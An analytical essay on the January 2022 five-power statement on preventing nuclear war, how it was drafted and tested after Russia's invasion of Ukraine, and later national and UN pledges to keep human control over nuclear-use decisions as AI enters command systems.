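# The January 2022 five-power statement on preventing nuclear war as a base for commitments on AI

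## How the five leaders agreed the statement, and what it says

On 3 January 2022 Xi Jinping of China, Emmanuel Macron of France, Vladimir Putin of Russia, Boris Johnson of the United Kingdom and Joe Biden of the United States issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. They affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed that sentence in 1985, but the five had never endorsed it together. The statement has five paragraphs and does not mention artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and researchers have since tried to add a promise that humans, not AI, will control nuclear weapons.

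The 2022 statement is a declaratory commitment, a public promise about policy with no treaty force and no means of verification. A promise about AI in nuclear forces would probably take the same form, since states do not let rivals inspect the computers behind their nuclear weapons. Its value would depend partly on how the five leaders came to accept the 2022 statement and how precisely they worded it.

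### The five, their talks and their command systems

The five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council and the only nuclear-weapon states under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty reserves that status for states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members have renounced nuclear weapons, and Article VI requires the five to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The treaty has 191 members, according to AFP's *World powers make rare pledge to prevent nuclear weapons spread* (2022). Four other states with nuclear weapons are outside both the treaty and the statement. India, Pakistan and Israel, which has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003. Members meet roughly every five years at a Review Conference, where the slow pace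 of disarmament is a regular complaint.

Nuclear-policy officials from the five states also hold informal, irregular talks with one another, known as the P5 process. A British defence secretary proposed the talks in 2008, and the first conference took place in London in September 2009, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). One of the five acts as coordinator, in principle for a year, and organises a formal conference and the expert meetings around it, as the Arms Control Association's *France to Coordinate P5 Process* (2021) explains. The talks have produced modest results, including a glossary of nuclear terms, exchanges on doctrine and an occasional communiqué.

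Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends or withholds the order. Satellites and radars pick up what may be a missile launch. Officers judge whether the signal is real and what else the adversary is doing. Staff put options before the leader, who decides, and secure links carry the order to submarines, silos and aircraft. AI can enter this chain at four points:

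- warning, where software sorts real launches from false alarms in sensor data;
- analysis, where it combines intelligence into a picture of what an adversary intends;
- the drafting of options, where it proposes or ranks responses;
- the transmission of orders, where it routes and authenticates messages over a damaged network.

The software does not have to make the decision at any of these points. A leader can keep the sole right to order a launch and still act on a warning, or choose from a list of options, produced by software.

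### From Reagan and Gorbachev to the five

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva from 19 to 21 November 1985. Their joint statement, which the Reagan Library (1985) reproduces in full, opens a passage on security with their agreement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also stressed the importance of preventing any war between their countries, "whether nuclear or conventional", and renounced the pursuit of military superiority. They agreed to accelerate their arms negotiations, endorsed the principle of 50 per cent cuts in nuclear arms, promised to settle verification measures during the talks, and asked experts to study the idea of centres for reducing nuclear risk.

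The idea of having all five repeat the sentence predates the Biden administration. The European Leadership Network, a London-based group of former officials and experts that campaigned for the sentence, reports that China had called for this for several years, and that Russia said it had asked Donald Trump in 2018 to reaffirm the words with Putin. In 2020 the United States balked at a proposal for a joint declaration, according to the Arms Control Association. But Biden reaffirmed the principle with Putin on 16 June 2021. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Vladimir Vladimirovich Putin of Russia* (2021) has three short paragraphs and commits the two countries to one practical step, a bilateral dialogue to prepare for future arms control.

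Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, then said he hoped the whole group would follow. *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022), from the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, recounts this and adds that Russia and China confirmed the principle between themselves on 28 June. Their English wording was looser, saying that nuclear war "has no winners and should never be unleashed". The journalist John Gittings noticed in *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022) that the Chinese foreign ministry left that part out of its own summary.

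Britain and France still had doubts. Some diplomats told the European Leadership Network that the sentence was self-evident, and others that it would constrain nuclear policy unnecessarily. These objections conflict, because a principle already implicit in policy could hardly constrain it. Perhaps British and French officials had not settled what the sentence would oblige them to do.

### Rival accounts of the drafting

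On the day the statement came out, Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called it a document "formulated on our initiative", in remarks that TASS published as *Joint statement of five nuclear powers' leaders initiated by Russia*. Fu Cong, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's arms-control department, gave a different account at a briefing the next day. He said China had nudged all parties towards the central sentence and had pushed for the clause on not targeting nuclear weapons at one another or at any other state, according to the ministry's official summary, *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2022). In an interview for CGTN's *China hopes P5 commits to mutual no first use of nuclear weapons* (2022), he added that China had been the first of the five to advocate the central sentence and that the document had taken two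 to three years of work.

On 4 January, a reporter asked the US State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, about the Russian claim. The U.S. State Department's transcript, *Department Press Briefing* (2022), shows that he neither confirmed nor disputed it. He called the statement "extraordinary", said it came from the leaders, named Under Secretary Bonnie Jenkins as closely involved, and declined to discuss the diplomacy.

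The Russian and Chinese claims can both be true. Russia may have proposed a leaders' document after June 2021, and China may have been arguing for the sentence inside the group since before the American refusal of 2020. But both claims come from officials who had reason to want the credit.

France coordinated the P5 process throughout, having taken over from Britain in September 2020, and hosted the conference in Paris on 2 and 3 December 2021. France (2022) told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, that the Paris meeting had produced the first joint communiqué in many years, and then presented the leaders' statement. This does not establish that French officials drafted the statement. Britain appears in these accounts only as a reluctant party.

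The central sentence is missing from the Paris communiqué, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, and from the P5's *Strategic risk reduction* (2021), a joint paper dated 7 December for the Review Conference. It therefore reached a public text of the five only in the last weeks before the statement was published, whereas the assurance on targeting for which Fu took credit was already in the December paper. The European Leadership Network credits its own lobbying, which included a private letter to Macron in December. The timing is equally consistent with officials having agreed the sentence earlier and holding it for their leaders to announce. The network's account is also a campaigner's, and it misdates the statement to January 2021.

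The five had meant to publish at the Review Conference due to open in New York on 4 January. When the pandemic forced another postponement, they went ahead anyway. Zakharova told TASS this was because of the statement's "importance and self-sufficiency", which is plausible, since nothing in the text depends on the conference. The five also had a reason not to wait, as Russian troops were massing near Ukraine and US-Russian talks were to begin in Geneva on 10 January. Fu told CGTN that high tension in Europe made the document especially important.

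The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cites the five's wish to placate NPT members frustrated with them over disarmament as a motive for the statement. Gittings suggests they were worried more specifically about the appeal of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a complete ban that they had jointly denounced in 2018 and that had entered into force in January 2021. This is conjecture, but it is compatible with SIPRI's explanation.

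### The text, clause by clause

The official American version, the White House's *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022), includes a note that no original was available for verification. The verbs in the statement distinguish what the five leaders assert from what they only repeat or intend to do.

The leaders open by saying they "consider" preventing war between nuclear-weapon states and lowering strategic risks to be their foremost responsibilities. Zakharova read this as making any war between nuclear-armed states inadmissible, nuclear or conventional. The wording is weaker than that, because it states a responsibility rather than a prohibition, and "nuclear-weapon states" is the NPT's term for the five alone. The clause also doesn't cover war by one of the five against a country without nuclear weapons. In October 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative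 in Washington had proposed broader language, in which the five would recognise a special responsibility "to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used again" (NTI, 2021).

In the second paragraph, the leaders affirm the central sentence and also that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". This second affirmation does much to explain how all five could accept the first. China says that it would never use nuclear weapons first and calls its strategy one of self-defence. France's *National report pursuant to actions 5, 20 and 21* (2022) also calls the French deterrent "strictly defensive", yet France deliberately leaves undefined the circumstances in which it would use nuclear weapons, and it reserves the option of a single nuclear warning to an aggressor who threatens its vital interests. Both doctrines fit under "defensive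 purposes". The phrase describes how each state already sees itself, and it is hard to name a nuclear policy that any of the five would have had to give up to accept it.

The points the leaders *reaffirm*, or say they remain committed to, are older. They stress the importance of complying with existing arms-control agreements and restate the duty to negotiate under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gittings found this stronger than a statement by the five foreign ministers in March 2020, because the leaders quoted the treaty's words on ending the arms race "at an early date" and the ministers had dropped them. The gain is small, since those words had bound the five states since they joined the treaty. The leaders also reaffirm that none of their nuclear weapons are targeted at each other or at any other state. France has said the same about its own forces since 1997. Outsiders cannot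 verify these claims, because they cannot check what coordinates a missile's computer holds.

The rest of the statement expresses intentions. The leaders intend to keep seeking diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontations and prevent an arms race, desire a security environment more favourable to disarmament, and are resolved to pursue dialogue. The five powers had gone further on the arms race in a September 2016 joint statement on nuclear testing, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints. There they affirmed their "intention never to engage in such an arms race".

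Each of the five states intends "to maintain and further strengthen" its national measures against "unauthorized or unintended use" of nuclear weapons. This intention bears directly on command and control, and any later promise about AI would most naturally build on it. But each state chooses its own measures and does not have to report on them to the others. France, for instance, states that strict procedures prevent any use without the president's order, and that it can disclose little about these procedures because they are so sensitive.

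The leaders also left both adjectives undefined. "Unauthorized" plainly covers a launch by a rogue officer or an intruder in the network, and "unintended" covers an accident. It is harder to classify a launch that a president orders because a warning system has wrongly reported an attack. That order is authorised and, in the ordinary sense, intended. Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn (2022) welcomed the text on behalf of NTI in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, and their first request was for stronger safeguards against "unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken use". The word "mistaken" covers the president's order. It is the most important of the three for AI in warning and analysis, because a faulty machine there would do harm by misleading someone with full authority to act.

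The leaders also do not mention AI or any other particular technology. They do not promise to refrain from using nuclear weapons first. They set no timetable, provide for no verification and create no body to follow up the statement. In the P5 paper of December 2021, their officials had envisaged a working group of military and diplomatic experts on doctrine and risk reduction, but the leaders did not include it in their text. Fu did raise AI at his briefing, where he proposed that the five discuss it along with missile defence, outer space and cyberspace, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

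### First reactions

Most governments that responded welcomed the central sentence and asked for action. Germany did so within a day. On 25 January, the New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear states that presses for disarmament, called the sentence "an important signal". But it objected to the passage on the security environment because it thought the five were making their Article VI duty conditional on that environment improving.

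Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, was harsher in *On Nuclear Weapons, Actions Belie Reassuring Words* (2022). He argued that the statement falls far short of committing the five states to the steps needed to prevent nuclear war. He singled out the "defensive purposes" clause because its broad wording suggests that a state might use nuclear weapons to "defend" itself against non-nuclear threats as well. At the very least, he wanted no-first-use policies or a declaration that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter or answer a nuclear attack. He also contrasted the statement with current nuclear programmes, noting that China was on course to double or triple its land-based strategic missile force and that Britain had announced a higher ceiling on its warheads.

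SIPRI compared the statement with its 1985 precedent. Reagan and Gorbachev had attached their sentence to negotiations already under way, and a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles followed in 1987. The 2022 statement repeated the sentence but was "noticeably free of any concrete commitments or practical proposals", and SIPRI saw no sign of a similar process behind it. On this evidence, the sentence itself contributed little to the progress made in the 1980s.

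SIPRI nevertheless thought the text worth taking at face value, because the sentence has consequences whether or not its signatories wanted them. If nuclear war must never be fought, it is contradictory to reserve the right to start one, as four of the five do. A policy of no first use would in turn call for smaller forces, suited to retaliation rather than to fighting a war. A defender of deterrence can answer that the threat of first use is what stops the war from starting, and that the leaders themselves say nuclear weapons should deter aggression. Gittings argues that the threat is either a bluff, which an adversary may call, or a real threat to do what must "never" happen. The dispute is far older than the statement, but since January 2022 an interviewer has been able to put the question to any of the five countries' defence ministers in words that the minister's own government has endorsed,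 although a minister who answers badly faces no penalty.

SIPRI also argued that leaders who call avoiding war among themselves a foremost responsibility should be ready to compromise in the crises that could cause one, and it named Taiwan and Ukraine. It considered this more urgent because links between nuclear weapons and new technologies, including AI, were raising the risk of unintended escalation. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after Putin joined the statement.

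## What the statement did and did not restrain after the invasion of Ukraine

### The invasion and the alert order

Russian forces invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The central clauses of the 2022 statement did not cover the invasion, because they do not address war against a country without nuclear weapons. Putin did break an earlier promise, the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, under which Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in return for assurances against the threat or use of force. The closest clause in the 2022 statement is the intention to keep seeking diplomatic ways to "avoid military confrontations". Russia could claim to have done this, since it had been exchanging security proposals with the United States and NATO since December 2021.

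The nuclear threats are harder to classify. On the day of the invasion, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrence forces into a "special regime of combat duty", citing Western sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO leaders (Bugos, 2022, *Putin Orders Russian Nuclear Weapons on Higher Alert*). The next day the defence minister, Sergey Shoigu, told him that extra staff were on duty at the command centres of the missile forces, two fleets and the long-range bombers (Mazurenko, 2022, *Nuclear weapons*). American officials did not doubt the order but could not tell what else it had changed.

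An alert of this kind is hard to reconcile with the leaders' responsibility to reduce strategic risks. But when a reporter asked Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, whether Russia might use nuclear weapons, he replied "god forbid it" and called the order "a kind of deterrence". The 2022 statement allows that answer, and Putin's order did not breach it, because the leaders had affirmed that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war" and had not renounced threats or alerts. Deterrence works by threat, and the clause lets the government making the threat decide what aggression it is deterring, so a government can present almost any nuclear threat as deterrence.

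The statement's loose wording came from all five states. Thomas Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state, recalls that each insisted on additions that diluted the original Reagan-Gorbachev sentence (Countryman (2025), in *The Potential of the P5 Process*).

The United States loosely interpreted a different clause, in which the five leaders resolved to pursue constructive dialogue and made no exception for a signatory at war. On 26 February, Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman said the United States would not continue its strategic stability dialogue with Russia under the circumstances.

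### Who may call a threat defensive

When the Review Conference finally met in August 2022, Britain, France and the United States used the statement against Russia. In a text that the UK government published, they called on Moscow to recommit to it "in words and deeds". Their working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), in which they also pledged human control over nuclear weapons, opens by reaffirming the statement's central sentence. The three wanted the conference to condemn nuclear rhetoric meant for "military coercion, intimidation, or blackmail", but not threats that serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. They took the wording of this exemption from the 2022 statement.

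Rosa Hernández and Kimball (2022) report in *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine* that Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and others rejected the distinction and argued that all nuclear threats violate international law. The three powers had a point, since a threat that shields an invasion differs from one that deters it. But applying the distinction requires deciding who the aggressor is, and the statement has no provision for deciding that. Russia was claiming the same exemption. Delegates settled on a draft that would have committed all the nuclear-weapon states "to refrain from any inflammatory rhetoric" about nuclear use.

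That draft was not adopted, nor was the rest of the document, because Russia alone opposed it on 26 August over paragraphs on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops occupied. The 2022 statement did not cover the veto, since its signatories had not undertaken to agree on anything at the conference. The document had also contained a Russian and American pledge to implement New START in full and to negotiate a successor.

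In September Putin claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions, and Russian officials repeatedly suggested that their nuclear doctrine protected the annexed land, as The Moscow Times (2022) noted. This stretched the "defensive" clause further than the alert order had. If the land were Russian, a Ukrainian army trying to recover it would be the aggressor, and a nuclear threat against that army would count as defence.

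Moscow meanwhile kept affirming the principle. On 2 November the foreign ministry said "We fully reaffirm our commitment" to the January text, according to TASS's *Russia strictly adheres to principle of inadmissibility of nuclear war, MFA says*. It blamed others for the tension and said the most immediate task was to avoid "any military clash of nuclear powers". Vladimir Yermakov, a Russian official, had used the text in the same way that spring, as The Business Standard's *Russia says risks of nuclear war must be kept to minimum* recounts. On this reading, Western arms for Ukraine could draw NATO into the war, creating the kind of conflict the leaders had promised to avoid. This is a fair reading of the first clause, but it also lets a government that has started a war cite the statement to discourage others from helping the country it attacked.

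### New START, Belarus and the revised doctrine

New START, signed in 2010, capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each and provided for inspections and data exchanges. *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Meet in Dubai* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) reports that on 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, by then the last formal limit on the two strategic arsenals. Of everything Russia did in these years, this comes closest to a plain breach of the January 2022 statement, in which the leaders emphasised "the importance of preserving and complying with" their arms-control agreements. Emphasising the importance of compliance arguably falls short of promising it, and Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits, but it had stopped complying with the provisions that let the United States check. Sergey Ryabkov defended the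 suspension the following week, arguing that the Western aim of defeating Russia itself violated international agreements (Fortune, 2023).

Three days into the invasion, Belarus renewed its offer to host Russian nuclear weapons. In March 2023 Putin announced that he would station tactical nuclear weapons there, and in June he said the first warheads had arrived. The 2022 statement holds that "the further spread of such weapons must be prevented". Whether the stationing counts as spread depends on whether the word refers to territory or to control, and Russia says it has kept control. NATO governments make the same argument for the roughly 100 American bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, finds that argument unconvincing in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026). If the stationing in Belarus broke the clause,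 the United States was already in breach on the day Biden joined the statement. It is more consistent to hold that both governments interpret the clause loosely.

The revised nuclear doctrine that Putin approved on 19 November 2024 is a better test of how much a declaration restrains the state that makes it. Two years earlier, in the same document that reaffirmed the 2022 statement, the foreign ministry had said Russia might use nuclear weapons "exclusively" in response to weapons of mass destruction or to a conventional attack that put the existence of the state in jeopardy. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains that the new doctrine replaces the second condition with a "critical threat" to sovereignty and territorial integrity, and extends it to Belarus. This doesn't contradict the 2022 statement, because the five had never agreed on a threshold for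 nuclear use. The doctrine even shares the statement's vocabulary, defining nuclear deterrence as measures "to prevent aggression" against Russia and its allies, in the translation by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute (2024) at the US Naval War College. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), treats the change as an attempt to frighten NATO states out of supporting Ukraine and sees no greater danger of nuclear use in the current war.

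In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the New START status quo after the treaty ended, and Vorontsov (2025) promoted the offer at the UN in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor and no agreement to respect its limits. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, names the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as key obstacles to an extension. Expiry on the agreed date breaks no promise to comply, but it is hard to reconcile with the intention to "prevent an arms race", and the United States is at least partly responsible. Rauf points out that for the first time since 1972 no agreed ceilings, inspections or data exchanges cover the American and Russian arsenals.

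The other three have also moved away from that intention. China and Britain have not reversed the increases that Kimball criticised in 2022, and Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal. The next month, his foreign minister told the Review Conference that the increase had a "strict defensive character" and accused Russia of distorting "the original defensive nature of nuclear weapons" (France's *Statement by the Minister* (2026)).

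### The Review Conference of 2026

The next Review Conference, from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his last draft forward because he knew it lacked consensus. The main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball (2026) for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

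This dispute had little to do with the 2022 statement, but the successive drafts show which parts of it the five were willing to keep. The final draft kept the statement's central sentence. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the removal of references to no first use, a successor to New START and human control over nuclear weapons. Rauf reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in command and control. On disarmament more generally, Flatoff and Kimball found that the five worked together to remove specific commitments. Many states wanted a call for urgent negotiations, but the final draft offered only "constructive dialogue" that takes account of every side's security concerns, wording almost identical to the closing line of the 2022 statement. By 2026, then, the statement's wording could be used in place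 of stronger commitments.

### Whether the statement restrained anyone

One view is that the statement was empty, because a commitment compatible with what the five states did afterwards committed them to little. Russia threatened nuclear use, suspended a treaty and lowered its declared threshold, and could reaffirm the text throughout without penalty. The other four continued their nuclear programmes.

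The rival view is that the statement gave other governments a standard to hold the five to. The best evidence for this view comes from November 2022. On 4 November, Xi told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that countries should oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons and that nuclear wars must not be fought. Ten days later, according to the White House, he and Biden jointly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine, though the Chinese account omitted this. The G20 leaders then called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible" in a declaration that Russia accepted. That goes further than the January statement, in which the five reaffirmed the importance of "addressing nuclear threats" but did not renounce making them.

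But the timing weakens any claim that these words changed Russian behaviour. Putin had said on 27 October that Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, and the foreign ministry's reaffirmation came on 2 November. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 6* (2022) describes a collective softening of Kremlin rhetoric early that month. The softening began before Xi spoke publicly and before the G20 met. Private Chinese pressure may have come earlier, but if it did, China's importance to the Russian economy is at least as likely to explain the change as the sentence Putin had endorsed in January. The G20 leaders also did not quote that sentence.

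No state had used a nuclear weapon in war for 76 years before the statement, so continued non-use since 2022 would be expected with or without it. Putin may never have meant to carry out his threats. If he did consider it, he had other reasons to hold back, including the doubtful military value of a nuclear strike and an American warning in September 2022 of "catastrophic consequences". Crediting the statement would require evidence from inside the Russian government that officials weighed it when they decided, and no such evidence is public.

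A weaker form of the second view is still defensible. The text gave governments agreed words for criticising Russia, and Moscow evidently thought it worth publishing a formal reaffirmation while its threats were alarming other countries. This suggests that looking indifferent to the sentence would have done Russia some diplomatic harm. The harm would have been small, and Moscow also used the reaffirmation to press its case against the West.

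### The P5 process after the invasion

Dialogue is the only undertaking in the statement that outsiders can roughly track. Senior contacts almost stopped after the invasion. Countryman writes that, as of March 2025, the five had not met at the level of deputy minister since December 2021, and that officials two ranks lower had taken over, discussing only nuclear posture and risk reduction. These lower-level meetings were the only meaningful contacts between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts, and some participants found them more substantive than the senior meetings.

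The five states continued to rotate the chair despite the war. With the United States in the chair, they met in Dubai in February 2023, with defence and military officials present, and in Cairo that June, where they discussed doctrine and risk reduction, according to Al-Monitor (2023). Russia took over in August 2023 and convened meetings in Riyadh and Geneva. China followed in August 2024 and held a discussion of doctrines in Dubai that December. Britain took the chair in September 2025 and reported two meetings to the Review Conference, in a document that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints. The published accounts of the meetings seldom give more than the date, the place and a subject.

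Countryman later wrote in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that the process has had "virtually no visible accomplishments" in recent years. He doubted that the five could even repeat their one sentence, since each would probably insist on adding explanatory text. The Chinese, Russian and US presidents did repeat it in the Shenzhen declaration that November, without Britain and France. The process can also become an excuse for avoiding direct talks. Countryman complains that China treats its participation as an adequate substitute for talking directly with Washington. When an American official was asked in Congress that March whether his government had sought direct talks with Russia or China, he could only point to the P5 process.

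France took the chair in the summer of 2026 with a five-point agenda, which its foreign minister had announced at the Review Conference:

- measures to reduce strategic risks;
- a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons;
- the entry into force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty;
- discussions on strategic stability, on terms that allow for the smaller French and British arsenals;
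- more transparency in the national reports that NPT members submit.

Three of these points face open resistance from either China or the United States. China opposed references to a fissile-material halt in 2022, and told the 2026 conference that it had "no interest" in the multilateral stability talks the United States was proposing. American officials have attacked the test-ban treaty as unverifiable.

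Officials of the five met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, on the margins of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. They did not publicise the meeting. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) revealed it, based on anonymous accounts from diplomats. By November none of the five governments had published what was discussed or any outcome. Confidentiality may have made the talks franker, but it leaves other NPT members unable to judge whether the five did more than restate their positions. AI is not among France's five points, although it could come up under strategic risks. Experts from the five countries had asked for the link between AI and nuclear weapons to go on the official agenda, at first at working level, according to *P5 Experts’ Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a summary from the Geneva Centre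 for Security Policy.

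## The first pledges of human control, and the proposal that all five make one

### Three powers, then two

The promise that people will keep control of nuclear decisions came from France, the United Kingdom and the United States, not from the talks among the five. They made it in the working paper they submitted for the Review Conference on 29 July 2022, five months after the invasion of Ukraine. They wrote that, "consistent with long-standing policy", they would keep "human control and involvement" in every step "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The sentence does not mention AI, so it covers any machine, old or new.

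Three of the five signatories have already presented human control, along with the paper's other practices, as a way of carrying out the January 2022 statement. China and Russia had no part in the paper, which also condemned Russia's "reckless nuclear actions", so Russia was never likely to adopt it.

That October the United States repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. The SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the review's commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for the critical actions behind any presidential decision "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The word "terminate" extends the promise to ending a nuclear war as well as starting one. The report also notes that the Pentagon sets a lower standard for conventional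 weapons, asking only for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The United States then tried to spread the pledge to other countries. It considered including a sentence on nuclear weapons in its 2023 political declaration on responsible military use of AI, but left it out of the version it asked other countries to support. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states had objected in closed meetings that a promise to let humans decide on nuclear use might seem to legitimise a human decision to use the weapons. Zimbabwe (2025) later raised the same worry when it supported a UN resolution on the subject, insisting that its vote was no "license for any use or threat of use".

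In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the State Department, asked China and Russia to match the three-power pledge, according to Online.UA's *US has called on China and Russia*, which cites a Reuters report. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he said in a Fox News report carried by Nordot, adding that Washington "would welcome a similar statement" from China and Russia. He asked for parallel statements and did not propose a joint text by all five powers.

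Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16 and agreed that humans should keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI with care. Their statement was narrower than the commitment Dean had asked China to match, because it omitted the reference to actions "informing and executing" the decision.

### The General Assembly vote of 2025

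Mexico took the matter to the UN the following year. General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The demand is broader than either earlier pledge because it covers the whole command system, not only the decision to use nuclear weapons or the actions critical to that decision.

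The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, although four of the five powers had already endorsed its basic principle.

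In their *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States complain that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The complaint has some merit. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, accepts that cautious use could improve intelligence collection and situational awareness. But Australia and Switzerland had much the same complaint and voted in favour, so this is unlikely to be the only reason the three voted against. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggest that the nuclear powers were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The United States had also turned against UN work on military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions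 on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States opposed a broader resolution similar to one it had supported in 2024, and warned of "a global governance regime".

The same explanation of vote repeats the 2022 pledge almost word for word. Donald Trump was president by then, so the American pledge had outlasted the administration that made it, even as his diplomats voted against a UN version of it.

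Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasons for abstaining as similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan, which also abstained, argued that the resolution missed risks outside command and control and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose. Mexico had softened its draft to win over nuclear-armed states. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that the text had given up so much ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back".

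### What Russia has and has not said

Russia explained its vote on 30 October 2025, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any such discussion and should not separate it from strategic stability as a whole. He called the resolution premature because governments share no definition of AI or of human control, and said that any commitment made without shared definitions would be "speculative in nature". None of these objections was to human control itself. The point about definitions is fair, as the four cases below show, although Russia has not offered its own definitions for nuclear forces.

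Russia has gone further on military AI in general. It told the UN that it considers human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and that a human bears responsibility for decisions to use force. But the details of its position are looser, as it wants such weapons to allow for intervention by a human operator "or the upper-level control system", which, read literally, could be another machine.

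The closest Russian statement on nuclear use comes from Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces. In a December 2024 interview, translated by Su and colleagues, he said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because his forces had not fully studied the technology. This is a technical judgment about the present, which better technology could reverse. Sergey Ryabkov had a chance to say more in June 2024, a month after Dean's request, when someone at a Moscow conference asked him about nuclear security in an era of AI competition. According to Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era*, he answered that Russia's work on deterrence would keep it secure for decades.

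Su and colleagues conclude that the five have broadly accepted human control as an "implicit norm". This overstates the evidence for Russia, whose record fits keeping its options open as well as it fits accepting such a norm. By Rauf's account, Russia alone opposed language on AI in command and control at the 2026 Review Conference. Russia also objects to who writes these texts. In a statement to the OSCE, the European security organisation, it criticised a declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons, announced in Paris in February 2025, as "divisive", partly because so few states had joined it and they came from one side. Russia might find it harder to make this criticism of a text it had helped to draft.

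### Requests addressed to the five

Several researchers have asked for such a commitment, or for something stronger. *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* (Saltini 2023) examined how each of the five regards AI in nuclear command. It found that all of them increasingly recognise the implications, but that the prospect of a strategic advantage and the fear of falling behind might still push them into a race. In March 2024, at an event in Vienna co-hosted by the European Leadership Network, Alice Saltini, then at the network, recommended a risk assessment and a moratorium on putting AI into sensitive nuclear functions. A moratorium would go well beyond a promise of human control. Another report from the same European Leadership Network project asked for unofficial expert talks on "practical ways to assure human oversight".

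In a 2024 article, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that nuclear-armed states should agree on human control. They revisit that article in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), where they call China's agreement with the United States "a valuable first step" but describe overall progress as modest.

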